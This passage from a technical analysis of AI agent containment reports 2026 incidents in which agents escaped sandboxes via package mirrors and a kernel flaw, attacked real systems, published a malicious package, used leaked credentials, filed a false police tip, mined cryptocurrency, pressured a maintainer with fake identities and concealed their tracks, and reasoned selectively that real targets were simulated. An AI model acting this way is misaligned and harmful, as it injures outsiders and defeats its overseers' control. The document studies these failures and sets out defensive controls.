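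The risk also grows with the number of runs. Suppose, for illustration, that one run in 10,000 finds a usable flaw in a shared service. If runs are independent, the chance that at least one of 10,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. With 30,000 runs it is about 95%. A malware analyst who runs a sample once or twice can accept that failure rate, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Because the agents could pass on what they learned, one success was enough for hundreds of them.

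### The gateway as a target

Malware laboratories have always had a similar weak point. A gateway that inspects or rewrites a sample's messages has to process whatever the sample sends, and a flaw in that processing would expose the machine that enforces the rules. GQ's containment server had this weakness whenever it altered traffic. Researchers could accept the risk because malware authors usually finish a program without knowing which gateway it will face. An agent, however, can still change its plan after it encounters the gateway, and can spend days studying error messages and trying other approaches.

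From inside the sandbox, a package mirror looks like one of the imitation internet services that malware analysts use. In a typical malware laboratory, the machine that runs INetSim forwards nothing to the outside, so a sample that took it over would still be unable to reach the internet. But a mirror that fetches packages on demand is connected to the internet, so it needs the same defences as any other gateway.

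An operator could get closer to the INetSim arrangement by splitting the work between two machines. One would fetch and check packages when a researcher asks for them. The other would serve the copies and have no way to connect to the internet. The agent could no longer request a package that nobody had anticipated, which is a real loss on open-ended tasks. If the agent broke into the second machine, it would gain only access to other runs, and the operator could prevent that too by giving each run its own read-only copy.

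Moving the model link out of the sandbox creates another gateway of this kind. On Hawk, the program that controls the run has open access to the internet because it has to call the model and install packages. It also reads everything the untrusted sandbox sends back. AISI recognises the same danger in its own toolkit, where an agent might one day use its output to attack the controlling program. Moving the link is still an improvement, because the agent can't simply read a key from its own files. But the operator should include the controller when assessing what the sandbox can reach.

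### OpenAI's repairs

As emergency measures on 20 July, OpenAI blocked all outgoing traffic from its research sandboxes, required small virtual machines for every run and cut back the connections to WebCache. It soon removed Artifactory from the environment. Meanwhile, JFrog was patching Artifactory for its other customers, and Willison (2026) points out that the release notes credit OpenAI with eight separate vulnerabilities. Patching alone was no longer a credible plan because the rebuild of 6 July had lasted less than two days.

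In August, OpenAI published its longer-term design, which has four main parts that concern the network boundary. They address different failures, and only some would have closed the path that agents used in July.

| Repair | What it guards against | Effect on the July path |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines for high-risk code | An agent taking over the host machine or its neighbours | None, because the path ran through a permitted service |
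| Two network layers, at the sandbox and at the cluster around it | One faulty rule exposing everything | Closes it only if the outer layer also restricts the package service |
| Fewer shared services, with tighter limits on the rest | Indirect paths | Closes it if the package service goes or loses its outside connection |
| Boundaries that workloads can't alter | An agent opening new routes after gaining control of a system | None, but it should prevent the load balancers of 19 July |

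Virtual machines are worth having for other reasons, one of which is that containers share a kernel with their host. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that the company, whose software made containers popular, now runs each coding agent in a small virtual machine instead. On 19 July, agents used a recently published flaw in the shared kernel to get from one of Artifactory's containers onto the host machine. Artifactory is a supporting service, so this reason for using virtual machines applies to supporting services as much as to the sandboxes.

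The value of a second network layer depends on whether it fails independently of the first. If each layer fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are unrelated, both fail together once in a million. If one administrator credential can switch off both, the second layer adds almost no protection against an agent that steals that credential. OpenAI says that the layers are independent and that compromised services won't be able to change them. The events of 19 July suggest that this separation will be the hardest part to get right, since agents obtained credentials for the systems that store such network rules.

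The new design also leaves a service that needs defending. High-risk runs are not allowed direct or indirect internet access, but they may use a cached source of internet content when a particular task needs it. Other research can use the same service to fetch live pages with case-by-case approval. This access is much narrower than before, but the service will sit between many agents and the internet, as the package mirror did in July.

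OpenAI plans to have its own models test these boundaries regularly, because a series of unrelated changes can open a network that is closed today. In the company's example, engineers change one system without realising that the security of another depends on it.

### Rules for evaluators

Anthropic reached similar conclusions after a different failure. Its incidents happened in an outside company's test environment where someone had left internet access on by mistake. In its account of 31 August, Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices that it says it also follows.

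By default, these evaluations must run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection should be to the model's API, and the API keys should stay outside the sandbox so that an agent that takes it over can't steal a key and run the model from somewhere else. The evaluator must check the configuration before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its scope.

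This rule is stricter than "no internet" because it covers every connection that leaves the environment. A package mirror on the evaluator's own network would break the rule even if the sandbox had no direct internet access. Evaluators who think the rule covers only internet access could repeat OpenAI's mistake.

Anthropic also wants evaluators to attack the sandbox before using it. The model first examines the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The test runs under close human supervision, with the internet disconnected, and ideally inside a second sandbox.

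Such a trial can expose an insecure sandbox, but passing it is only weak evidence that a sandbox is secure. If 100 escape attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3% at the 95% confidence level (the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts). At that rate, 10,000 runs would produce about 300 escapes. Anthropic suggests testing at length because evaluators may repeat a test thousands of times. A short trial can't replace removing a connection that the task doesn't need.

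UK AISI's guidance leaves more to the evaluator's judgement. The protocol that accompanies its toolkit rates isolation separately for the tools the model may use, the protection of the host machine, and the network. Evaluators choose a level for each according to the risk. This is sensible because a sandbox can be strong in one area and weak in another. After its own incident in July, AISI added that researchers must now justify internet access instead of having it by default, and that containment should not depend on the model's compliance.

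Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave interim advice on 20 August, which formal guidance will eventually replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice includes a four-level scale for network restrictions, which the technology news site DIGIT describes as running from unrestricted access to no external access with a locally hosted model. OpenAI's evaluation could have looked close to the most restrictive level, because it had no direct internet access and the model ran on the company's own machines. The scale is useful only if the operator applies it to everything the sandbox can reach.

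The Centre also suggests proxies that require a person to approve unusual connections, much as Botlab did for spamming bots. That could work for a handful of long evaluations, but nobody could keep up with the approvals across tens of thousands of runs.

Software can prevent some mistakes more easily than guidance can. METR programmed Hawk to reject certain contradictory settings, such as a request to keep one part of a sandbox offline when another part's settings would put it online. Under the standard setting, the author of a task decides what the task can reach. Under the strict setting, which METR recommends, the person running the evaluation decides, and Hawk rejects a task that asks for internet access if that person hasn't named any hosts.

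### What closing the services costs

In July OpenAI said that it was accepting strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". It did not estimate the slowdown, but some effects are known. OpenAI disabled ExploitGym and on 25 July stopped all work with the research model behind most of the attack. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for review at the end of August. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

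These difficulties come mostly from repairing an environment in a hurry. Running without shared services afterwards may be much easier. Amazon already runs programming tasks this way, and found in a test that blocking outgoing traffic rarely changed whether a correct patch passed. Operators can often prevent even those failures by installing the necessary files beforehand. This takes more storage and maintenance, since thousands of separate images are harder to keep current than one shared mirror. Tasks in which the agent has to choose its own software would be affected most.

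Closing the network can also do harm if nobody adjusts the tasks. On 8 May an OpenAI agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive, which it could not reach, so it tried to break through the package mirror. An operator who removes a service therefore has to find the tasks that relied on it and repair or drop them. Anthropic's practices include checking that each challenge can be solved, for much the same reason.

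The case for removing shared services is strong for cybersecurity evaluations, because there are relatively few tasks, the operator can prepare each one in advance, and the agents are looking for flaws because the task requires it. Ordinary training is harder to decide, since keeping the shared mirror there would be convenient. The trouble at OpenAI began in ordinary training, with the spreadsheet and then with a task that needed a missing protein file. Strict rules limited to tasks labelled high-risk by subject would have missed both. It seems safer to close indirect paths for every capable agent and make exceptions for particular tasks, which OpenAI's limits across its research clusters partly do.

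Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. That is probably right when an agent must share a connected service with thousands of others. The view is less persuasive for a programming task that can run with every file already in place, because the agent has no mirror or cache to turn into a relay. It would have to break out of the sandbox itself, so the operator could concentrate on defending that one boundary.

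## Agents given access to the live internet

OpenAI's agents had to exploit a flaw in a permitted service to reach outside systems. Other agents have caused trouble without bypassing any barrier, because their operators had connected them to the internet on purpose or had controlled outgoing traffic too loosely. The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 case happened during an evaluation, and Anthropic's October 2026 disclosure covers evaluations and internal use. An earlier case at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, happened during training.

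### AISI's cybersecurity tests

In late July, while comparing two cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks), AISI ran a capture-the-flag task 122 times with agents built on seven different models. The agents had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target system. They had internet access, and the developers' misuse filters were off.

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs, which are too few to rule out unsanctioned actions in up to about 7% of their runs.

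The rates of 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by more than chance would usually produce, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them, so one run may have raised the count in the runs that followed.

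One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort. It submitted malicious code to a public open-source project, researched the project's maintainers, and created several fake identities to pressure one of them into accepting the change. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code, and planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to find them.

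The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment, much as a malware analyst would. AISI found no resulting harm, and it worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left and notify the users they had contacted. But it concedes that several attempts nearly succeeded and that they failed because people were careful.

The task partly explains the agents' misbehavior. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. Other agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions needed for the intended solution, so correcting the prompt would not have been enough. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this hadn't seemed clearly necessary for models that already had alignment training (training to act as their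 developers intend).

An explicit ban would have had no downside, but it might not have been enough. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the evaluation as a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. In September, AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than the company's earlier models did.

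AISI urges caution about the July case. It observed a few events under very specific conditions and can't estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The models it tested were not commercially available in that configuration. AISI also couldn't establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

AISI now requires researchers to justify live internet access. It previously allowed access by default because it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A default makes this mistake easy because nobody has to reconsider the decision when a new model arrives. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so its loosest rules had applied to tests in which agents were supposed to carry out attacks.

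UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most evaluation work around the end of September, with tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned tests.

### Claude on real websites

The cases Anthropic reported in October 2026 were milder, and at least one arose from a task unrelated to hacking. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) sorts them into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool.

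Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes the best-documented case, a false tip to police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form there, indicating that it might have information about a case.

Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them, so it did almost no practical damage. But they pointed out that such cases involve grieving families, and said technology companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

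The police site worked as designed, since its tip form is meant for the public. The model also did roughly what the task asked, which was to think of something a visitor might do on the page and then do it. The mistake was running that task on live pages chosen at random. If the model had been working on a copy of the site, the tip would not have reached the police.

In another case, Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic describes most of the behaviours as persistence, meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

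Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact and considers the October cases much less severe than those it disclosed in July and September, in which security tests had live internet access by accident. That ranking seems fair for the police tip, but outsiders can't check it for most of the other cases because Anthropic withheld many details and the names of the organisations, partly at the organisations' request. Anthropic notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House.

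Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also suspended live web access for internal evaluations, which protects outsiders during those evaluations even if the new training doesn't work.

### An agent in training at Alibaba

The Alibaba case became public around the start of 2026. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by the ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team, describes the training of ROME, an agent model for programming and other computer work. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's servers. Some were attempts to reach internal network resources, and others involved traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

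The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the alerts kept recurring at irregular intervals. When the researchers compared the alert times with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with runs in which the agent was using tools and executing code. In one case, the agent opened a connection to an outside machine that could have given someone remote access to the server. The agent also diverted processors from training to cryptocurrency mining. It had not been told to do either, and did not need to do either to complete its tasks.

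The matching times and the model's own logs are good evidence that the agent caused the traffic. The evidence about why it did so is weaker. The team calls the behaviour a side effect of reinforcement learning, but doesn't report how many runs were involved or how the model behaved before that stage of training, so readers can't tell whether the training made such behaviour more common.

It is also unclear whether the agent broke through a control. The team writes that the behaviour fell outside the intended sandbox. Its platform can set outgoing network rules for each sandbox, but the account doesn't give the rules for these runs. The agent reached the outside machine through a connection opened from inside the sandbox, which suggests that the rules were too loose.

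Some of ROME's training did not need the internet. To train the agent to shop, the team built a simulated store from real product catalogues and checked whether the agent had bought an item that matched the request. After the incident, the team wrote tasks with hidden temptations to act unsafely and trained the model on example runs that avoided them. This training may reduce the behaviour, but a server that can't open arbitrary outside connections is protected even if the training fails.

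### Why a list of approved sites is not enough

A malware analyst can often sort traffic by its destination. When Kreibich and colleagues let a spam bot contact its controller, for example, the traffic went to a server that criminals owned and used for a single purpose. Destination is a less useful guide to an AI agent's traffic, because the sites the agent needs usually belong to people outside the experiment and have many uses.

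GitHub is an obvious site to approve for an agent that has to download security tools, but AISI's agents also used it to submit malicious code and leave messages for each other. A list of approved sites that included GitHub would have allowed all of this, but leaving GitHub out would have blocked many of the downloads. Similarly, an agent allowed onto a shop's site to read reviews could also post one, open an account or place an order.

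An operator can write narrower rules, such as allowing only GitHub addresses that lead to downloads. GQ's rules for malware were often this narrow, and they worked because one malware family makes only a few kinds of request. For agents, somebody would have to write and maintain such rules for every site. The proxy enforcing them would have to decrypt the traffic, since encryption hides everything except roughly which site the agent is visiting. Nobody could write these rules in advance for a task like the one in Philadelphia, which used pages chosen at random.

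A rule that detects when an agent submits a police tip may still miss the harm, because true and false tips are sent in the same kind of request. A test by the security company Aikido shows a similar problem with bookings. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* reports that in nine of ten runs, an agent using a simulated gym's booking system got around a limit on when members could book. In two runs it also cancelled another invented member's reservation, which the system should not have allowed. The agent had a legitimate reason to use the system, so a list of approved sites would not have stopped it. An operator who relies on such a list also relies on the security of every site on it.

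A list of allowed sites is still useful because it limits how many outsiders an agent can reach. A short list could have kept AISI's agents off the file-transfer service they used to contact strangers. But the operator also needs some control over what the agent does on the allowed sites.

### Letting an agent read without letting it act

A proxy can let through requests for pages and block those that submit data, as METR's normally does on the strict setting. This relies on a loose convention that requesting a page doesn't change anything. Opening an unsubscribe link, for example, may request a page and also remove someone from a mailing list. Some search pages submit the visitor's query as data, so the rule can also block harmless reading.

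An agent with read-only access can still do harm. Willison (2026) describes how a researcher got a Claude agent to leak a user's personal data even though its web tool could only fetch pages. In some of Anthropic's October cases, Claude reached data behind a restriction or fetched pages in a way its tool was meant to prevent. A rule against submitting data might not have stopped these cases. Still, limiting agents to read-only access would rule out most of the ways they can disturb strangers, while barely hindering a search task.

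For tasks that involve forms, the operator can let the agent fill in the form but block its submission. The government website case suggests that telling the model to stop there isn't reliable, so software outside the model has to block the submission. In training, the scoring program can then compare the completed form with the correct answer. The agent practices everything up to the final click, but doesn't learn to handle the error messages or requests for more information that the site might return after submission.

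Anthropic has a related control in Claude in Chrome, the version of its agent that works in a user's browser. A classifier either blocks actions it flags as risky or pauses them until the user approves. Anthropic warns users that some risk remains and advises them to stick to trusted sites for sensitive work. The control depends heavily on how well the classifier identifies risky actions, and submitting an ordinary-looking form on a police site could be hard to classify.

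A test account is one that the operator creates for the agent, with invented personal details and little or no money. Test accounts limit what the agent can lose or spend, and make its activity easier to find and undo. They don't protect other users of the site, as the cancelled gym booking shows. An agent can also register a new account and use that instead, so the operator needs to block registration.

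Human approval is the most flexible of these controls, because a person can judge an action that no rule anticipated. In AISI's incident, the project maintainer was in effect performing this check without having agreed to do so. Approval works best when there are few actions to review. If every run ends with one submission that takes 30 seconds to review, an evaluation the size of AISI's, with 122 runs, would take about an hour to review. A training job with 500 updates of 128 runs each would need 64,000 approvals, or more than 500 hours of one person's time. Reviewers working at that pace would probably miss things.

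Judging from the published descriptions, the controls would have had quite different effects on the three best-known cases.

| Control | AISI's agents on GitHub | The false police tip | ROME's outside connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only web access | Blocks new accounts, messages and code submissions | Blocks it | Blocks it if the proxy drops everything except web requests |
| Holding forms before submission | Partial, since programs can send code to GitHub without a form | Blocks it | No effect |
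| Test accounts | Little effect unless registration is blocked too | No effect if the form is open to anyone | No effect |
| Human approval of submissions | Blocks the attack if the reviewer recognises it | Blocks it if the reviewer realises that the tip is invented | No effect unless running code also needs approval |

Read-only access is the most effective of the four controls because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a harmful action. It is also the only one that would probably have stopped ROME's connection, which didn't involve a website. The other three are useful when an agent has to submit something, and they work better in combination. For example, holding a form until a person approves it can stop a harmful submission that the classifier misses.

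### The case for keeping some live access

AISI gave agents internet access in its tests because a capable human attacker would have it. An attacker who gets stuck can look up documentation or download another tool, and an agent that can't do so may perform worse than the same model would if a criminal were using it. This is a serious argument for allowing internet access in safety tests, where underestimating a model can be more dangerous than overestimating it. Operators can install common tools beforehand, but they can't anticipate everything an agent will try to use.

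Copied websites also leave out changing layouts and the other party to a transaction. Developers can add these to a copy once they think of them, but live sites also expose agents to problems nobody anticipated, which are often the ones that make an agent fail after release.

Another argument for live access is that it exposes bad behaviour developers wouldn't otherwise have known to look for. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests didn't reveal how severely its models could misbehave, as they did when its security tests were accidentally connected to the internet. AISI also hadn't anticipated what its agents did in July. But Järviniemi and colleagues then reproduced much of that behaviour in a simulation, so researchers can study it without involving strangers. Seeing the real incident helped them decide what to simulate, but that is a poor reason to arrange another.

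The largest developers have moved away from live access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, describes offline environments for training and evaluating its most advanced models. OpenAI was prepared to resume frontier training this way, which suggests that most of the work doesn't require the real internet. Any gaps in what the models learn may only appear when customers use them on real websites.

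The exceptions that seem easiest to justify are reading web pages through a read-only proxy and making a small number of real transactions late in development. The transactions could take place on sites whose owners have agreed to them, with a person approving each one. At 30 seconds each, a thousand approvals would take a little over eight hours. The owners' agreement matters as much as the approval, because an agent's order or booking makes work for somebody even when the task required it.

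## Agents that mistake the real internet for a simulation

A program inside a sandbox can mistake an artificial environment for a real one, or a real one for an artificial one. These mistakes have very different consequences for malware and for AI agents.

| | Program judges its surroundings real | Program judges its surroundings simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings are real | Malware attacks the victim. An agent has reason to be careful, if it knows which systems its task covers. | Malware usually stays quiet and spares the victim. An agent may harm real systems that it takes for props. |
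| Surroundings are simulated | Malware reveals itself to the analyst. An agent behaves roughly as it would outside and harms nobody. | Malware hides, and the analyst may pass it as safe. An agent harms nobody, but its behaviour may be a poor guide to what it would do outside. |

Evasive malware that mistakes a real computer for a sandbox usually holds back to avoid exposing itself to an analyst, so disguising a computer as a sandbox can deter some of it. An agent doesn't have this reason to hold back during a task. If it concludes that a company's server is simulated, it may attack more freely. An artificial appearance that protects a computer from malware could therefore put that computer at greater risk from an agent.

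### Four incidents in seven runs

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations for unintended internet access. A week later, after searching 141,006 runs, it reported three incidents involving six runs. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff found a batch of records that the search had missed. These records contained a fourth incident, which involved one run from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, covers all four.

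Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from many evaluations unrelated to hacking. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, then had a Claude model review the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that matched. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is good evidence that such cases were rare, but the filter would have missed any run that showed none of those signs. Victims' reports are a weak backup, since neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion.

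All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside company. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts didn't specify which systems were in scope. In each run, one agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours, without the safeguards against misuse that Anthropic adds to its released models.

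In the January run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It recognised that the exercise was now impossible and tried to end the run, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this. It tried seven more times. Between attempts, it found a route to the internet, gained administrator access to a third party's machine, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its computing allowance.

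Claude Opus 4.7 accounts for four of the seven runs. Its fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company, and after failing to break into the intended system, the model found that company's web application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it found the application after about 1,800 actions. The model downloaded users' email addresses, read their data and deleted an account. It stopped only when the application no longer responded.

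The third model was an internal research model that Anthropic considers about as capable as Claude Mythos 5. Its target was set to run for only 24 hours and shut down partway through the exercise. While looking for the missing machine, the model reached the real internet and spent about 50,000 tokens working out whether the internet was real. It decided it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet, assumed nearby systems were other competitors' targets, and broke into one. Later it recognised the name of a real company, ruled the system out of scope and stopped.

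Anthropic is most concerned about the run by Mythos 5. A document in the exercise mentioned a software package that didn't exist on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software, and Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name. Most of the run's 1,881 actions went into getting the package published, and at one point the model looked for money to pay for what it needed. Anthropic commented in July that a human participant going to such lengths would probably have realized that this was no longer just an exercise.

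### The scanner that leaked its credentials

PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour, but 15 outside machines had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors, which routinely install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials while installing the package, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the vendor's live database.

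The vendors' sandboxes were supposed to run unknown programs. The failure was that one of them held credentials that worked on a production system. In 2016, Yokoyama and colleagues sent a harmless program to analysis services, and it returned details that could identify a sandbox. The agent's package returned credentials that gave access to the company running the sandbox. Anyone running such a scanner has to assume that a sample can read and send out everything in the sandbox, so credentials stored there should not work anywhere else. Fake credentials are fine and may help draw out malicious behaviour.

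Mythos 5 mistook the scanners for scripted actors in its exercise. The mistake was partly understandable, because malware sandboxes tend to look artificial. But an artificial machine can belong to a real company and hold real passwords. An agent that treats signs of simulation as permission to attack could therefore be wrong to attack even when it correctly identifies a machine as artificial.

The exercise's designers could have removed this hazard by registering the package name before the first run, much as Marcus Hutchins registered the unclaimed domain that WannaCry contacted.

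### Anthropic's change of explanation

In its July account, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs the agent). It argued that the models were wrong about where they were, arguably with good reason, because the prompt had misinformed them. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

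By 31 August Anthropic had added two alignment problems to the operational one. The September assessment confirmed them and called them biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on) and recklessness (pursuing the task even when this could do harm). Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

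The first explanation was more incomplete than wrong. Anthropic still thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but the lack of isolation doesn't explain why a model with an open connection attacked strangers for hours.

At the start of a run, a model had fair reason to believe the prompt. Suppose it trusted the prompt enough to put the odds of a live connection at 1 to 99, and that each sign of a real server, such as a genuine security certificate, is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If the signs are independent, each one multiplies the odds by four. After four signs the odds are 256 to 99, a probability of about 72%, and after five the probability is about 91%. Mythos 5 had access to the real internet for some 1,850 actions.

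The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the signs are independent. A simulation elaborate enough to include one fake certificate could include a thousand, so a model that assumes it is in a perfect replica can dismiss any number of signs that the network is real, as the internal research model did. Its theory should still have looked less plausible as the supposed replica grew, because somebody would have had to build it all for one exercise.

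The newest model's behaviour had reassured Anthropic, but that evidence also turned out to be weak. When researchers replayed the run from the point where the model had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If each set of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the chances were strongly correlated, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

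So far, this analysis comes mostly from the company whose models did the damage. Anthropic has commissioned METR to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, but METR doesn't appear to have published any findings yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's view of a different document, Anthropic's August risk report. The reviewers relied only on that report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

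### Changing the evidence in front of Mythos 5

To find out why Mythos 5 had kept going, Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of its run. They cut the record at a chosen action, changed what the model had just read, and let it continue while another Claude model simulated the replies of outside systems. Malware analysts similarly run one sample in several environments, but the researchers could change a single piece of evidence and keep everything else the same.

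To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet, they also showed fresh copies of the model one output each from the run, without any context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in its written reasoning only three times, or for about 1% of actions. It described the output as part of the simulation for 72% of actions and took no position for 27%.

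The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the fresh copies had to answer a direct question, while the model in the run didn't have to comment. The fresh copies also saw the outputs without the prompt's statement that there was no internet, which probably explains part of the gap. The model's silence on some outputs explains very little of the gap, since even among the outputs on which it took a position, it judged only about 1.5% real.

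The model's answers also changed during the run in a direction that the evidence doesn't explain. At many points in the record, researchers asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding to publish the package, it acknowledged a possible effect in about 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the package went online around action 1,400. Telling the model that its answer was a private note that no operator would read raised the share from 13% to 27%. Anthropic doesn't consider that a large effect, but the increase suggests that something besides the evidence was influencing the answers.

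In one replay, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When researchers asked why it was going ahead, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. When researchers challenged similar admissions of possible harm, the model withdrew them 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions 7% of the time. Even the lower estimate wouldn't justify an attack, since at 2% about one in fifty such runs would hit a stranger.

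Stronger evidence that the system was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. Researchers added this evidence when the model was about to commit to publishing the package. The share of replays in which the model said the system was real, or might be, rose from about 11% to 88%. But it took actions outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without the added evidence. Each replay lasted only five turns, which was too short to test whether the model would have reconsidered later.

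An unambiguous statement worked better. When researchers inserted a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and was not an emulated service, the model stopped trying to publish the package by its original route in every replay. In 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead. The model evidently would not knowingly pursue a real target, but real servers rarely come with a statement that they are not part of an exercise.

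In the last experiment, researchers inserted a message just before a harmful action, reminding the model that only the systems named in the task were in scope and that it should not interact with any others.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Three turns is a tiny fraction of a run with 1,881 actions, so an instruction in the opening prompt could lose much of its effect long before it matters. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity overrides the instruction through a kind of momentum. It saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

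These experiments are better evidence of what sustained the attack than of how often Mythos 5 would begin one. Every replay started from a record in which the model had already left its intended environment, and some of those records also included harmful actions. The imitated replies may also have been unconvincing. Other AI models classified most of the results, and Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than any single percentage.

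Researchers also tried to read the model's internal activity. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly called its environment simulated, they found an internal signal that the environment was real. This may mean the model had doubts it didn't write down. But the method can produce false explanations, and Anthropic regards the result as inconclusive by itself.

AISI found an even more persistent pattern when it replayed its own incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked an open-source maintainer on GitHub. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its earlier work with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues edited this summary to say, in up to 16 ways, that the maintainer was a real person or that the internet was real. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack was harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16 edits, it still attacked in every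 replay. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one clear statement was enough to stop the original route. The position of the statement may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in output the model had just read, before the model had committed to the plan. AISI put its corrections in a summary of past work, when the attack was about to begin.

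Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, but a person who uses such a tool would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary carelessness should produce some mistakes in the other direction, so the one-sidedness is good evidence of bias.

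### Real targets that a model thinks are in scope

Opus 4.7's reasoning described the company's site as real and its users as real people, so it hadn't mistaken the real internet for a simulation. When researchers asked whether the company was a real business, it answered yes 89% of the time, but in 75% of answers it also claimed to have permission to access the system. Because the site was reachable and had the right name, it usually guessed that the company had made an arrangement with the exercise's organisers.

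Further evidence that the company was real therefore made no difference. Opus 4.7 interacted with the site in about 69% of unmodified replays, and in 67% of replays that added a registration record showing a long-established business. A notice on the site refusing access reduced the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interactions were read-only. A firmer note from the operator stopped all contact.

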